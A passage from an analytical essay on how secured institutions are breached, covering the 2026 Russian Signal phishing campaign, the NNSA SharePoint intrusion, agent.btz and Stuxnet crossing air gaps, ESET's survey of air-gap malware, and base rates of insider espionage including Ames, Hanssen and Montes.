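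By June the attackers had added a third request, for the key that unlocks a backup of the account, according to FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). The key let them read old messages as well as new ones. A victim who opened a new account with the same phone number was not necessarily safe, because the stolen key remained valid until the victim generated another. The agencies attributed the campaign to officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and to others working for the Russian military services.

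The known victims included Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament, and, according to German media, two government ministers. Bernhard (2026), in *Signal Phishing Attack*, also lists Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service. A career in intelligence evidently doesn't make someone immune to a fairly crude message from a fake support account. Dutch intelligence services said the campaign had also affected Dutch government staff, according to eWeek's *Russian-Linked Phishing Campaign Targets Signal, WhatsApp Users*.

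The FBI and CISA did not say how many people the attackers had approached, but Amnesty International's security lab has a partial count. TechNadu's *Russian Hackers Target 13,500 Signal Accounts in Hijacking Campaign* reports that the lab's head, Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, started investigating after he received one of the messages himself. His team found one of the attackers' tools and could see the phone numbers of potential victims in its database. He told *Der Spiegel* that the database held more than 13,700 numbers in January, in remarks quoted in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026).

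Nobody outside the campaign can currently calculate its success rate, because the two available numbers cover different things. The FBI's "thousands" of stolen accounts covers a worldwide campaign by more than one group of hackers up to March, whereas Amnesty's 13,700 comes from the database of one tool in January. The attackers may also not have written to everyone in that database. Taking "thousands" to mean only 2,000 and dividing by 13,700 would give a success rate of about 15%, well above the click rates at Oak Ridge and the regulator, but the true rate could be several times lower.

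The attackers' next step after each success is clearer. They copied the victim's contacts and wrote to those people. Each success therefore supplied new targets, which a single email to a fixed list would not do. The new targets could include officials who would never have answered a stranger but were in a victim's address book.

The German authorities issued their first warning about a week after the news site netzpolitik.org reported on the attack in Germany on 28 January 2026. They told a parliamentary committee that they had learned of the attacks only in January, but Reuter writes that a member of parliament targeted in late 2025 may have informed them earlier.

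The response since then has affected some of the attackers' equipment but has not ended the campaign. Bernhard (2026) reports in *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche* that the FBI announced in late June that it had seized 26 web addresses connected with the attacks, and that it offered up to $10 million for information about the people behind them. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said users would see additional warnings and would no longer be able to accept an unknown contact with a single click.

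Such warnings are less effective against messages that appear to come from someone the target knows. In November 2026, *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) reported a new wave of phishing in France and Germany. A French lawyer received a message that appeared to come from a good friend with whom he often discussed politics. In Germany, attackers posing as a journalist invited about half a dozen other journalists to join a discussion of the negotiations over Ukraine. Links in the messages were meant to give the attackers access to the recipients' accounts on Telegram, another messaging app. It is not yet known whether any of the German attempts worked.

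### How a vetted person becomes reachable

Someone with a security clearance may spend the day in a guarded building, on a network with no outside connection, and then go home with an ordinary phone. Isolation protects only the network in the building, and the people who monitor that network can't see a private messaging account. Nobody else has to approve what the owner does with that account, so divided authority doesn't protect it either. Of the four protections, only vetting still applies at home, and it does little against deception.

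Officials use such apps partly because the government advised it and because its own systems did not meet their needs. After Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, CISA urged people at high risk to use encrypted messaging. The Record's *FBI warns of Russian, Iranian cyber activity involving messaging platforms* reports that the director of national intelligence told Congress that Signal comes preinstalled on US federal devices. A government watchdog found that the Defense Department had no secure messaging platform of its own for coordinating sensitive operations.

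Officials then discuss sensitive matters in the app. In 2025, members of the US cabinet used Signal to discuss the timing of air strikes in Yemen and the aircraft involved, and accidentally included a journalist in the chat. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had broken the department's rules for handling sensitive information. No attacker was involved, but anyone who had taken over a participant's account could have read the messages without breaking into a classified network.

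Attackers can also use a hijacked account to reach other people. The intruders at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used one employee's private email account to write to 16 colleagues. An attacker with a minister's Signal account could do the same more convincingly, having read how the minister writes, whom they trust and what they are working on.

The FBI and CISA described attackers using stolen accounts to read messages, copy contacts and send more phishing messages. They did not report in either notice that anyone had used a stolen account to enter a classified system. To get further, an attacker would have to persuade the official or a colleague to carry something into the isolated network or to act on a false message at work. Each of these approaches has its own chance of failing, and this campaign provides no rate for either.

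### An intrusion that needed no deception

In July 2025, hackers got into the network of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, without having to fool any of its staff. They exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before Microsoft had fixed it. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reports that the Energy Department's press secretary confirmed the breach.

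Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, reports that the agency was one of hundreds of organisations affected. Microsoft named three Chinese groups that had been exploiting flaws in SharePoint since as early as 7 July. The Energy Department said its own systems were affected on 18 July. Because so many organisations were hit in so short a time, the agency may well have been caught in a broad campaign rather than targeted for its work on weapons.

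Training could not have prevented this attack, because nobody had to click on anything, and an institution with a phishing rate of zero could still be exposed to it. Quartz reported that the flaw affected only organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers. A department spokesman, quoted by Israel National News, said that the department's widespread use of Microsoft's cloud service had limited the damage to a small number of systems.

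As in the phishing cases, the intruders in the SharePoint hack are not known to have reached anything secret. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) attributes this to an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, who spoke within days of the intrusion. At Oak Ridge in 2011, by comparison, malicious software stayed hidden for about a week before it sent anything out.

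## Classified and isolated networks: the 2008 Pentagon infection and Stuxnet

Oak Ridge's spokeswoman said that the 2011 phishing attack did not reach the lab's classified networks. In the autumn of 2008, however, a malicious program called agent.btz got into the US military's classified networks. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it spread on thumb drives and other removable storage. No published account of the infection mentions a phishing email.

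The main official account is *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), by William Lynn, who was deputy defence secretary when he disclosed the details. He wrote that the infection began with a flash drive in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, and spread unnoticed on both classified and unclassified systems. *Lynn* (Garamone, 2010), a Pentagon news service report on a talk he gave, says the worm crossed between them when somebody used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace* (Chesney, 2011), a legal commentary on later press reporting, adds that NSA analysts found the worm on SIPRNet and JWICS, the military's secret and top-secret networks.

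The military needed nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work to remove the infection, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010). The Pentagon banned thumb drives in November 2008 and kept the ban until February 2010. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, said that during the clean-up he asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month.

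The infection also hastened a reorganisation. In June 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the military's scattered network-defence groups to merge into a new Cyber Command, which began work in May 2010. Senior officers had been considering such a merger before the worm appeared, so the infection was probably not the only cause.

"We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," Lynn said in the talk, which the Council on Foreign Relations hosted and transcribed. He called the intrusion "a fairly shocking development".

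The networks were classified but not fully hardened. The military had presumably vetted their users for security clearances. But the networks were only partly isolated. Shachtman describes SIPRNet and JWICS as having "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet, and staff also carried data across by hand, which one person could do alone. Monitoring can't have been very good if a senior commander was unable to find out how many computers there were. The case shows that someone could get a program into a partly isolated secret network in 2008, but it is much weaker evidence about a network with all four protections.

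### The dispute over who was responsible

Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malicious code on the flash drive. He didn't name the country, but the press had mentioned suspicions of Russia since the story broke in November 2008. Officials at the time thought the infection serious enough to brief President George W. Bush, as NDTV recounts.

Some of the people who had fought the worm doubted Lynn. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated "Very Low" risk in 2007. Turning off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a newly inserted drive was enough to stop it from spreading through drives. Shachtman asked why a spy agency would launch such a feeble attack. One officer told him that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that months of forensic work had not established who was responsible this time.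 Outside computer experts also found Lynn's account hard to believe, according to SecurityWeek.

When Shachtman put the objection to him, Lynn repeated that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" and declined to discuss the forensic evidence. He agreed that it was not the most capable threat, and said this supported his point, since even a weak attack had compromised the networks. That is a fair argument about the defences, but it doesn't show who the attacker was. Lynn was also promoting a policy, since his article partly argued for the new command. But he had access to secret evidence that the doubters may not have seen. Senior officials at the time seem to have shared his view. Chesney describes them rejecting a counterattack because agent.btz looked like espionage and not an outright attack.

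More than a decade later, experts still disagreed about who was behind agent.btz. The security company ESET (2021), which reviewed all the known malware built for isolated networks, notes that some attribute it to Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence, but that others are not convinced.

The dispute has limited bearing on how the worm got in. On either account, someone with authorised access carried it across the gap, apparently without knowing it, and nobody has reported that an attacker talked that person into anything. If the infection was an accident, the classified networks were so easy to enter that a common worm did it by chance. A spy agency that planned it would still have depended on a stranger plugging the right drive into the right machine.

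### Whether secrets left the classified side

Lynn wrote of a "digital beachhead" from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, and of a program "poised to deliver" operational plans, but he didn't write that it had delivered any. An officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had collected, whether any had got out, and who had received it. General Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, spoke of "a serious intrusion into our classified networks" but gave no details, according to The Washington Times (2010).

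The worm could have carried data out of the classified networks on removable drives, though there is no public evidence that it led to a leak. One argument that little or nothing escaped is that the worm needed to contact a server on the internet, which the classified networks hardly touched. Shachtman quotes a colleague's view that intruders would have had no way to use the hidden access, or even to know that the worm had got in. But ESET counts agent.btz among tools that carry information out of isolated systems on removable drives, and a worm that arrives on one drive can put stolen data on the next. Someone would then have had to plug that drive into a connected computer, which isn't far-fetched with so many drives in use.

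Lynn also wrote that adversaries had taken thousands of files, including weapons blueprints and operational plans, from the networks of the United States, its allies and contractors. He presented these thefts as separate from the 2008 intrusion and didn't say that any of the files came from a classified network.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Agent.btz is not known to have damaged anything, but Stuxnet, widely believed to be a joint US-Israeli program, physically broke equipment at an isolated site. It targeted the underground plant at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that separate the type of uranium useful for fuel and bombs). David Sanger, a New York Times journalist, told PBS that computers cut off from all networks had frustrated the NSA for years, and that the leading example was the computers running Iran's enrichment programme.

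Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* explains that the malware repeatedly closed certain centrifuge valves at the wrong moment, causing gas to build up inside and damage the machines. It estimates that the attack destroyed 1,000 centrifuges and delayed the nuclear programme by several years. Yonah Jeremy Bob's Jerusalem Post article, *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, puts the number destroyed at around 2,000. Both figures are outsiders' estimates.

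The attackers wrote the destructive instructions in advance for a particular set of machines. They couldn't run the plant as they liked. Breaking equipment is much simpler than controlling it for months against its owners' wishes, and even breaking it required detailed knowledge of how the plant worked.

### The reports of a recruited insider

For years nobody outside the operation could explain how Stuxnet got into Natanz. Two investigations, published in 2019 and 2024, traced the infection to a person recruited by the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. The Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk worked on both investigations, which differ on important details.

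In the first version, the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the AIVD for help in 2004. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who posed as a mechanic for a front company to get inside the complex. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) adds that he entered several times and collected information about the control computers, and that the Americans and Israelis used this information to adapt the malware. Around September 2007 he brought the malware in on a USB stick. Four Dutch and foreign intelligence sources confirmed the AIVD's contribution.

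The second version replaced the Iranian with a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben. He did business in Iran, had an Iranian wife with family there, and joined the operation in 2005, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* adds that his employer in Dubai serviced Iran's oil and gas industry. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reports that Stuxnet most likely arrived in a water pump, not on a USB stick, and that van Sabben probably didn't know the details of what he was doing. He died in a motorcycle crash in Dubai two years later.

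The second investigation, by the newspaper de Volkskrant, drew on more interviews, with dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services. But most of the sources are anonymous, and anonymous sources have now supported accounts involving two different men and two different objects. Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher at Erasmus School of Law, cautions that the AIVD's active participation is still an assumption.

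The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied it. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024), a record of questions in the Dutch lower house, the responsible minister declined to discuss the "alleged involvement" because the law requires secrecy about the services' methods. The parliamentary committee that oversees the services held an extra meeting about the reports on 18 January 2024. Afterwards it saw no reason to ask further questions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten over haar werkzaamheden* (2025). The ministers may have satisfied the committee that everything was in order, or that there was little to the story, but the published record doesn't show which.

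Both investigations agree that a recruit with a business reason to visit the plant helped to get Stuxnet inside, so this seems likely. His nationality, the object he carried and what he knew are much less certain. If the 2024 version is right, the AIVD persuaded him to work for it, and someone then deceived him by not telling him about the most important part of the job.

### How much time and money it took

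The request to the Dutch reportedly came in 2004 and the sabotage in 2007, about three years later. The operation needed at least two intelligence services, or three if the reports about the AIVD are correct. It also needed programmers who understood industrial machinery and people who could find out what equipment was in the plant.

Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said Stuxnet cost one to two billion dollars to develop, according to De Volkskrant's 2024 investigation. OODA Loop's summary of the investigation, *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, uses the lower figure. If the range is right, the attackers spent between half a million and two million dollars on each centrifuge they destroyed. Even a tenth of the lower figure would be far more than criminals spend to break into a company.

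The attackers later found a way in that didn't depend on an agent inside the plant. In 2009 and 2010 they released updated versions of Stuxnet at five Iranian companies that supplied industrial systems to nuclear facilities, according to NL Times. The program then spread to tens of thousands of computers worldwide, which led to its discovery by researchers in 2010. Infecting suppliers may have been easier than placing an agent, but it gave the attackers less control over where the program went.

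### Seventeen sets of tools, all using USB drives

Two famous cases can't show how attackers usually get into isolated networks. ESET's review is more useful because it compares all 17 sets of malicious tools for isolated networks that were publicly known by 2021. Three appear only in leaked documents, and ESET found no samples of them in use.

All 17 known designs used USB drives to move data across the gap, so a person had to carry something in every case. Academic researchers have demonstrated more exotic ways to send data out of an isolated computer, but ESET found no well-documented case of an attacker using one. Sanger did describe an NSA technology that hides a small radio transmitter in a thumb drive or circuit board, but someone still has to get the altered hardware into the building.

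Most of the tools work in stages and don't need an accomplice. The attacker first infects an ordinary, connected computer at the target organisation, often by email. The malicious program waits until someone plugs in a drive, then copies itself onto it. When the drive later reaches an isolated computer, the program either starts by itself or tricks the user into opening it. It copies files onto the drive and sends them to the attacker when someone next uses the drive on a connected computer.

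In a smaller number of cases, no connected computer was involved, and ESET concluded that the attacker must have had an operator or collaborator on site. That person prepared the drive, ran the program on the isolated machine and took the results away.

The first stage of the more common method is the same sort of phishing that works against companies, and there is no obvious reason for it to fail more often. But the attacker needs particular victims. Suppose an institution has 1,000 staff, 50 of whom sometimes carry drives to its isolated network. If the attacker emails everyone and 5% run the malicious program, it infects about 50 computers, but only two or three of those belong to people who carry drives. One of those people then has to carry an infected drive across, and the program has to run on the isolated network. An attacker who knew who the 50 were could email only them and expect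 the same two or three victims, with much less risk that somebody would report the emails.

More recent cases fit the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that used custom tools against an embassy's isolated systems, very probably to steal confidential information. The newest published example is a campaign that the security firm Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a state-backed North Korean group (Park, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, 2026). One of the group's tools disguises malicious files on a removable drive as the owner's documents, so that the owner infects the next computer by opening one. Another uses the drive to carry commands into the isolated network and data out of it.

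Park explains what these tools can do but doesn't identify an isolated network that they entered. The bait in the campaign was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. This choice suggests that the group was targeting people interested in North Korea's view of events, who are not the most obvious people to have access to an isolated network.

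### Whether the carrier was persuaded, careless or unaware

The person who carries the device across the air gap is often the weak point, but in most of these cases attackers did not need to persuade that person to do anything.

| Case | Who carried the device | What the carrier probably knew |
|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz, 2008 | Someone moving data between military networks | Nothing about the worm |
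| Stuxnet, 2007 | An engineer recruited by the AIVD, according to press reports | That he worked for the AIVD, but perhaps not what he carried |
| Most tools in ESET's review | Staff using drives in their normal work | Nothing |
| The rarer tools in ESET's review | An operator or collaborator on site | That they were helping an attacker |
| North Korean tools, 2025 | The owner of an infected drive | Nothing, as the files looked like their own |

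It is harder to call the person who moved the data careless, because the Pentagon banned thumb drives only after agent.btz had spread, and that person may have been doing a routine job in the usual way. An isolated network still needs new data, software updates and documents from outside, and someone has to bring them in. The ban lasted only 15 months and the Pentagon then modified its rules, which suggests that the military found it hard to do without the drives. An organisation can reduce the number of people who bring material in and check what they carry, but its network will gradually become less useful if it lets nothing in.

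Whether these cases count as social engineering depends on the step being considered. An email that tricks an employee into infecting a connected computer clearly counts, as does a malicious file that looks like the user's own report. A worm that runs automatically when someone plugs in a drive deceives the user only in that the drive seems harmless. Over 75% of the tools ESET reviewed used malicious shortcuts or files that run automatically, and over the preceding decade Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts. Such fixes close off automatic routes, so attackers may come to depend more on a user opening something, as the North Korean tools already do.

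Few of the cases involved real persuasion, and the facts of the best-known one, Stuxnet, are the least settled. The Stuxnet reports describe a service that spent years on one man with unusually good cover. They don't include how many other people the services approached and failed to recruit, so they give no success rate per approach. Cleared staff who choose on their own to copy secrets and take them home also defeat isolation, but they need neither malware nor an outsider's USB drive.

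### What isolation changed

Isolation made entry slower. The attackers who tricked one Joint Staff recipient in 2015 controlled the unclassified email system within an hour, while those behind Stuxnet took about three years to get into Natanz. ESET says breaching an isolated network takes much more resources than breaching one connected to the internet, and concludes that every group behind the tools it reviewed belonged to the most capable class of attackers, mostly associated with governments. Agent.btz is the exception, since an old and unimpressive worm was enough to get in, and possibly nobody aimed it at the military.

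Entry also seems to have become rarer. Seventeen known sets of tools in about 15 years is roughly one a year, whereas Verizon's latest annual report covers more than 22,000 breaches. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one set of tools can be used against many victims and there are far fewer isolated networks than companies. No one has published how many isolated networks exist or how many attempts failed, so a rate per approach or per organisation can't be calculated. Still, the gap is so large that isolation very probably explains some of it.

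Isolation most clearly limited attackers' control over their tools. About half the tools in ESET's review could only send data out, so their operators couldn't update them or give them new orders once they were inside. The rest could receive commands, but mostly just a few simple ones, such as copying files of a certain type, and each exchange had to wait for somebody to carry a drive back and forth. This is good enough for stealing documents, but it would seriously handicap an attacker who needed to react to defenders within minutes. A program sent in with complete instructions could still do a lot of damage, as Stuxnet did.

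Isolation also makes malware harder for defenders to discover. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send any. The earliest known tool for attacking isolated networks dates from 2005, but the first public description of it appeared in 2014, according to SecurityWeek. With delays this long, some of the tools used against isolated networks today are probably still unknown.

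## Spies and leakers inside intelligence agencies

People who already work on a classified network can copy its secrets without malware, and some take out only what they remember. The fullest public data on such insiders are in Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study for the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences and draws mostly on published accounts. It includes people who defected, died or agreed to plead guilty to a lesser charge, as long as there was clear evidence against them. It also counts failed attempts and some offences that few people would call spying, such as illegally exporting military technology.

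Herbig divides the offenders by when they began. The most recent group has 67 people, who started between 1990 and 2015.

| Offenders who began in 1990–2015 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 39 of 66 | 59% |
| Recruits | 27 of 66 | 41% |
| Recruits of a foreign intelligence service | 16 of 66 | 24% |
| Recruits of friends or family | 11 of 66 | 17% |
| Passed information to someone | 48 of 67 | 72% |
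| Held no current security clearance | 29 of 67 | 43% |

Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter of the known offenders, and more than twice as many volunteered. Volunteers most often contacted a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies they were likely to approach.

Some of the 67 had jobs unrelated to classified work, such as pizza parlour clerk, truck driver and taekwondo instructor. Of the 62 offenders since 1947 who had no clearance when they began, 21 relied on an accomplice with access, 16 passed only unclassified information, and ten offered what they remembered from an earlier job. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, never had access to anything classified, but she spied for 30 years with her husband, who worked at the State Department. He memorised documents or took notes, and she transcribed them and sometimes delivered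 them by swapping shopping carts with a Cuban agent in a supermarket.

Recruits seem to be better at spying than volunteers. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers the first 150 cases. All but one of the people recruited by a foreign service passed information, whereas the authorities stopped about a quarter of all 150 offenders before they could pass anything. A volunteer has to find a buyer, who may be an undercover FBI agent. If recruits are also harder to catch, they make up a larger share of all spies than of known spies.

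Foreign services appear to have depended heavily on finding recruits with an existing loyalty or grievance. They had recruited two fifths of the spies who had relatives, close contacts or business abroad, but only 6% of those without such ties. Money was a motive for only 28% of the 1990–2015 group, and 68% received no payment, though some of them were arrested before anyone could pay them.

### The rate per person

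Calculating a rate also requires the number of people with access. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, counts 4,243,937 people eligible for a clearance in October 2019, of whom 2,949,756 had access to classified information. In Herbig's most recent group, 37 offenders held a clearance when they began, or about 1.4 a year over 26 years. The rate is 37 ÷ (26 × 2,949,756), or roughly one new known offender a year for every 2.1 million people with access.

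| Group | Known offenders, 1990–2015 | People with access, 2019 | Known rate per year | Rate if one in ten is caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access | 37 | 2.95 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 210,000 |
| Top Secret | 26 | 1.25 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 130,000 |
| Secret or Confidential | 11 | 1.70 million | 1 in 4.0 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| Foreign services' recruits | At most 16 | 2.95 million | At most 1 in 4.8 million | At most 1 in 480,000 |

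The last row is a maximum because some of the 16 recruits may not have had a clearance.

The 2019 count is a rough substitute for the whole period, because nobody knows how many people had access in the 1990s. The first official total, for October 2010, was 4,266,091, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A year earlier, a government watchdog had estimated 2.4 million, excluding some intelligence staff. The Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports that the total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4,249,053 in 2015. These totals include people who are eligible for access but don't have it. That group is growing, and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, puts it at more than 3 million in the Defense Department alone in early 2026.

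If the average number of people with access was half the 2019 figure, the rate would double. At least six other offenders had held clearances earlier, and including them would raise the rate by about a sixth. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about how many spies were never caught.

The table's last column assumes that the authorities expose only one spy in ten. This is a guess, since Herbig and Wiskoff consider the number of undetected spies impossible to know. On that assumption, about 14 people with access start spying each year, or 0.0005% of them. A rate of even 1% a year is very hard to believe, because it would mean about 29,500 new spies annually, with the authorities exposing only one in 20,000.

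People with Top Secret access go through the strictest vetting, yet their known rate is about three times that of people with lower clearances. Strict vetting may still help, because Top Secret material is worth more to a buyer, which gives foreign services more reason to pursue the people who handle it, and the authorities may also watch them more closely. But the difference suggests that the extra vetting doesn't fully offset the extra temptation.

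Comparing people with access to the general public has a similar problem, because most of the public has nothing secret to betray. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) puts the annual chance that a native-born American committed one of these crimes and was identified at about 1 in 13.1 million. Its data include many illegal arms exports. People with access are several times more likely than the public to be known spies.

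A quarter of the employees in Lain and colleagues' phishing study took a dangerous action within 15 months. As a yearly rate, that is tens of thousands of times higher than the rate for spying, even if only one spy in ten is caught. Spying is also a very different act from opening an attachment, which takes a second and may look like ordinary work. Most people in Herbig's data knew they were committing a serious crime, and many did it repeatedly. The data leave out cleared staff who were merely deceived, so the low rate doesn't mean cleared staff rarely fall for tricks.

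### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

The record looks much worse if we count agencies instead of people. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, each employed a major spy for years.

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who worked on Soviet counterintelligence, the job of finding and defeating Soviet spies. In April 1985, in debt after a divorce, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered secrets for $50,000. He spied for almost nine years and received more than $2 million. He betrayed most of the CIA's important agents in the Soviet Union, at least ten of whom the Soviet authorities executed. The CIA noticed that it was losing agents, but Ames passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. Investigators eventually matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, and he received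 a life sentence.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, volunteered to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. He spied until 2001, with long breaks, and earned $1.4 million in cash and other payments, according to Fox News. He never told his handlers his name. Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* lists aliases including "B" and "Ramon Garcia". Hanssen gave Moscow the names of Russians who worked for the United States and American plans to keep the government running in a nuclear war. The Daily Beast's *How a Double Agent Sold Out the FBI to Russia* blames Hanssen for the death of Dmitri Polyakov, one of the most valuable American agents, though Ames had betrayed Polyakov too.

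The FBI hunted for a mole for eight years and spent part of that time investigating an innocent CIA officer, the Deseret News recounts. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for material from Moscow's file on him. Hanssen had worked at the bureau for 27 years when agents arrested him in a suburban park where he left documents, according to PBS's *Judge William Webster, Director of the Security Review Commission*. He pleaded guilty and died in prison in 2023.

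Unlike the two men, Ana Montes was recruited. In 1984 she befriended Marta Velazquez, a fellow student at her graduate school in Washington who had been a Cuban agent for about a year. Velazquez assessed and recruited her. The following March, the two women travelled to Cuba through Madrid and Prague on false passports. Cuban officers taught them to receive coded radio messages and gave them practice lie-detector tests.

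Montes then joined the DIA and became its top intelligence official on Cuba. Over 17 years she gave the Cubans a great deal of American intelligence, including the names of undercover officers. She usually memorised documents at work and typed them up at home. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, sooner than planned, because it feared she would pass on plans for the American response to the 11 September attacks. She pleaded guilty in 2002 and left prison in 2023. Velazquez moved to Sweden, which has not extradited her.

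The Cubans recruited Montes as a student, when she already disliked American policy in Latin America but had no access to anything they wanted, and then waited. Her case is a strong example of what patient recruitment can achieve, but it is not an example of talking a serving DIA analyst into treason.

### Why a tiny rate still produces spies in every agency

If each person has the same small chance *p* of starting to spy in a year, and people decide independently, the chance that an organisation of *n* people gets at least one spy in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). Even if *p* is tiny, this chance is large when the organisation has enough people or enough years pass.

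The table applies the Top Secret rates to an imaginary agency with 20,000 cleared staff and to a team of 100 inside it.

| Group and period | Chance of at least one spy, known rate | Chance if one in ten is caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 people, 1 year | 1.6% | 15% |
| 20,000 people, 10 years | 15% | 80% |
| 20,000 people, 30 years | 38% | 99% |
| 100 people, 1 year | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 100 people, 30 years | 0.2% | 2% |

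So an agency could be almost certain to employ a spy at some point in 30 years, even though almost none of its staff would ever become one. More than a million people hold Top Secret access in the United States, so the country should expect about one new known spy a year from that group alone, which is what Herbig's data show.

Real intelligence agencies probably have more spies than the table suggests. At the known rate for everyone with Top Secret access, an agency of 20,000 would have one spy about every 60 years. At least three spies in the CIA were exposed between 1985 and 1996: Larry Wu-tai Chin, Ames and Harold Nicholson. The average rate is too low for the CIA because foreign services concentrate on it and its staff meet foreign intelligence officers as part of their work.

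An attacker who focused on the team of 100 would also have better odds than the table shows, though nobody knows how much better. Moscow could use whatever Ames happened to know, but an attacker who needed a member of that one team would have little use for a spy in another department.

### What vetting and monitoring missed

All three spies had passed the government's vetting, and they kept passing it while they were spying. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six Americans who were rescreened while spying and kept their clearances. They also concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy.

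Spies are hard to identify from warning signs. About 80% of the known spies had shown at least one kind of behaviour that the vetting rules treat as a warning sign, and a quarter had gone through a crisis such as a divorce or a death in the months before they began spying. But plenty of loyal employees also have debts and divorces, and spies are so rare that almost everyone who shows a warning sign will be innocent.

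Sometimes the agencies had better evidence and ignored it. FBI technicians found that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software on his computer. He told them he was trying to connect a colour printer, and the bureau took no action. After his arrest, a commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, blamed the bureau's "pervasive inattention to security", according to Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002). Hanssen had paid cash for a large addition to his house. CBS News reported that he told the commission that only a complete investigation of his finances could have exposed him.

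Closer checks did catch Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained young recruits and sold their names to Russia. He began spying in June 1994 and failed a routine lie-detector test in October 1995. This led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and they arrested him 13 months later, after he had exposed every trainee he had worked with.

Long spying careers also seem to have become less common. Herbig found that 37% of offenders who began before 1980 spied for at least five years, compared with 26% of those who began in the 1980s and 18% of those who began later. She calls the trend heartening, but some of it may arise because the data end in 2015. Someone who started in 2012 and went undetected for ten years could not appear in them.

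Of the four protections, divided authority did the least against these spies. An analyst has to be able to read intelligence on her own, and requiring a second signature can't keep her from remembering it. Isolation didn't help much either, because Montes memorized the information before leaving the building.

### Leakers without a recruiter

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira each took many secrets from classified networks, and there is no good public evidence that a foreign intelligence service recruited any of them. Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010. Manning took some of them off the network on a rewritable CD, which the Pentagon's earlier ban on thumb drives did not prevent. US prosecutors later accused WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, of encouraging Manning and agreeing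 to help crack a password, but Manning had already begun sending documents by then.

The government responded in November 2012 with a national programme against insiders who misuse their access. The following spring, Snowden, a contractor working for the NSA in Hawaii, left with a huge collection of documents and gave many to journalists. The programme was slow to start, and the Federation of American Scientists (2015) reported that the government had missed a December 2014 target for automated checks on the people with the most sensitive clearances.

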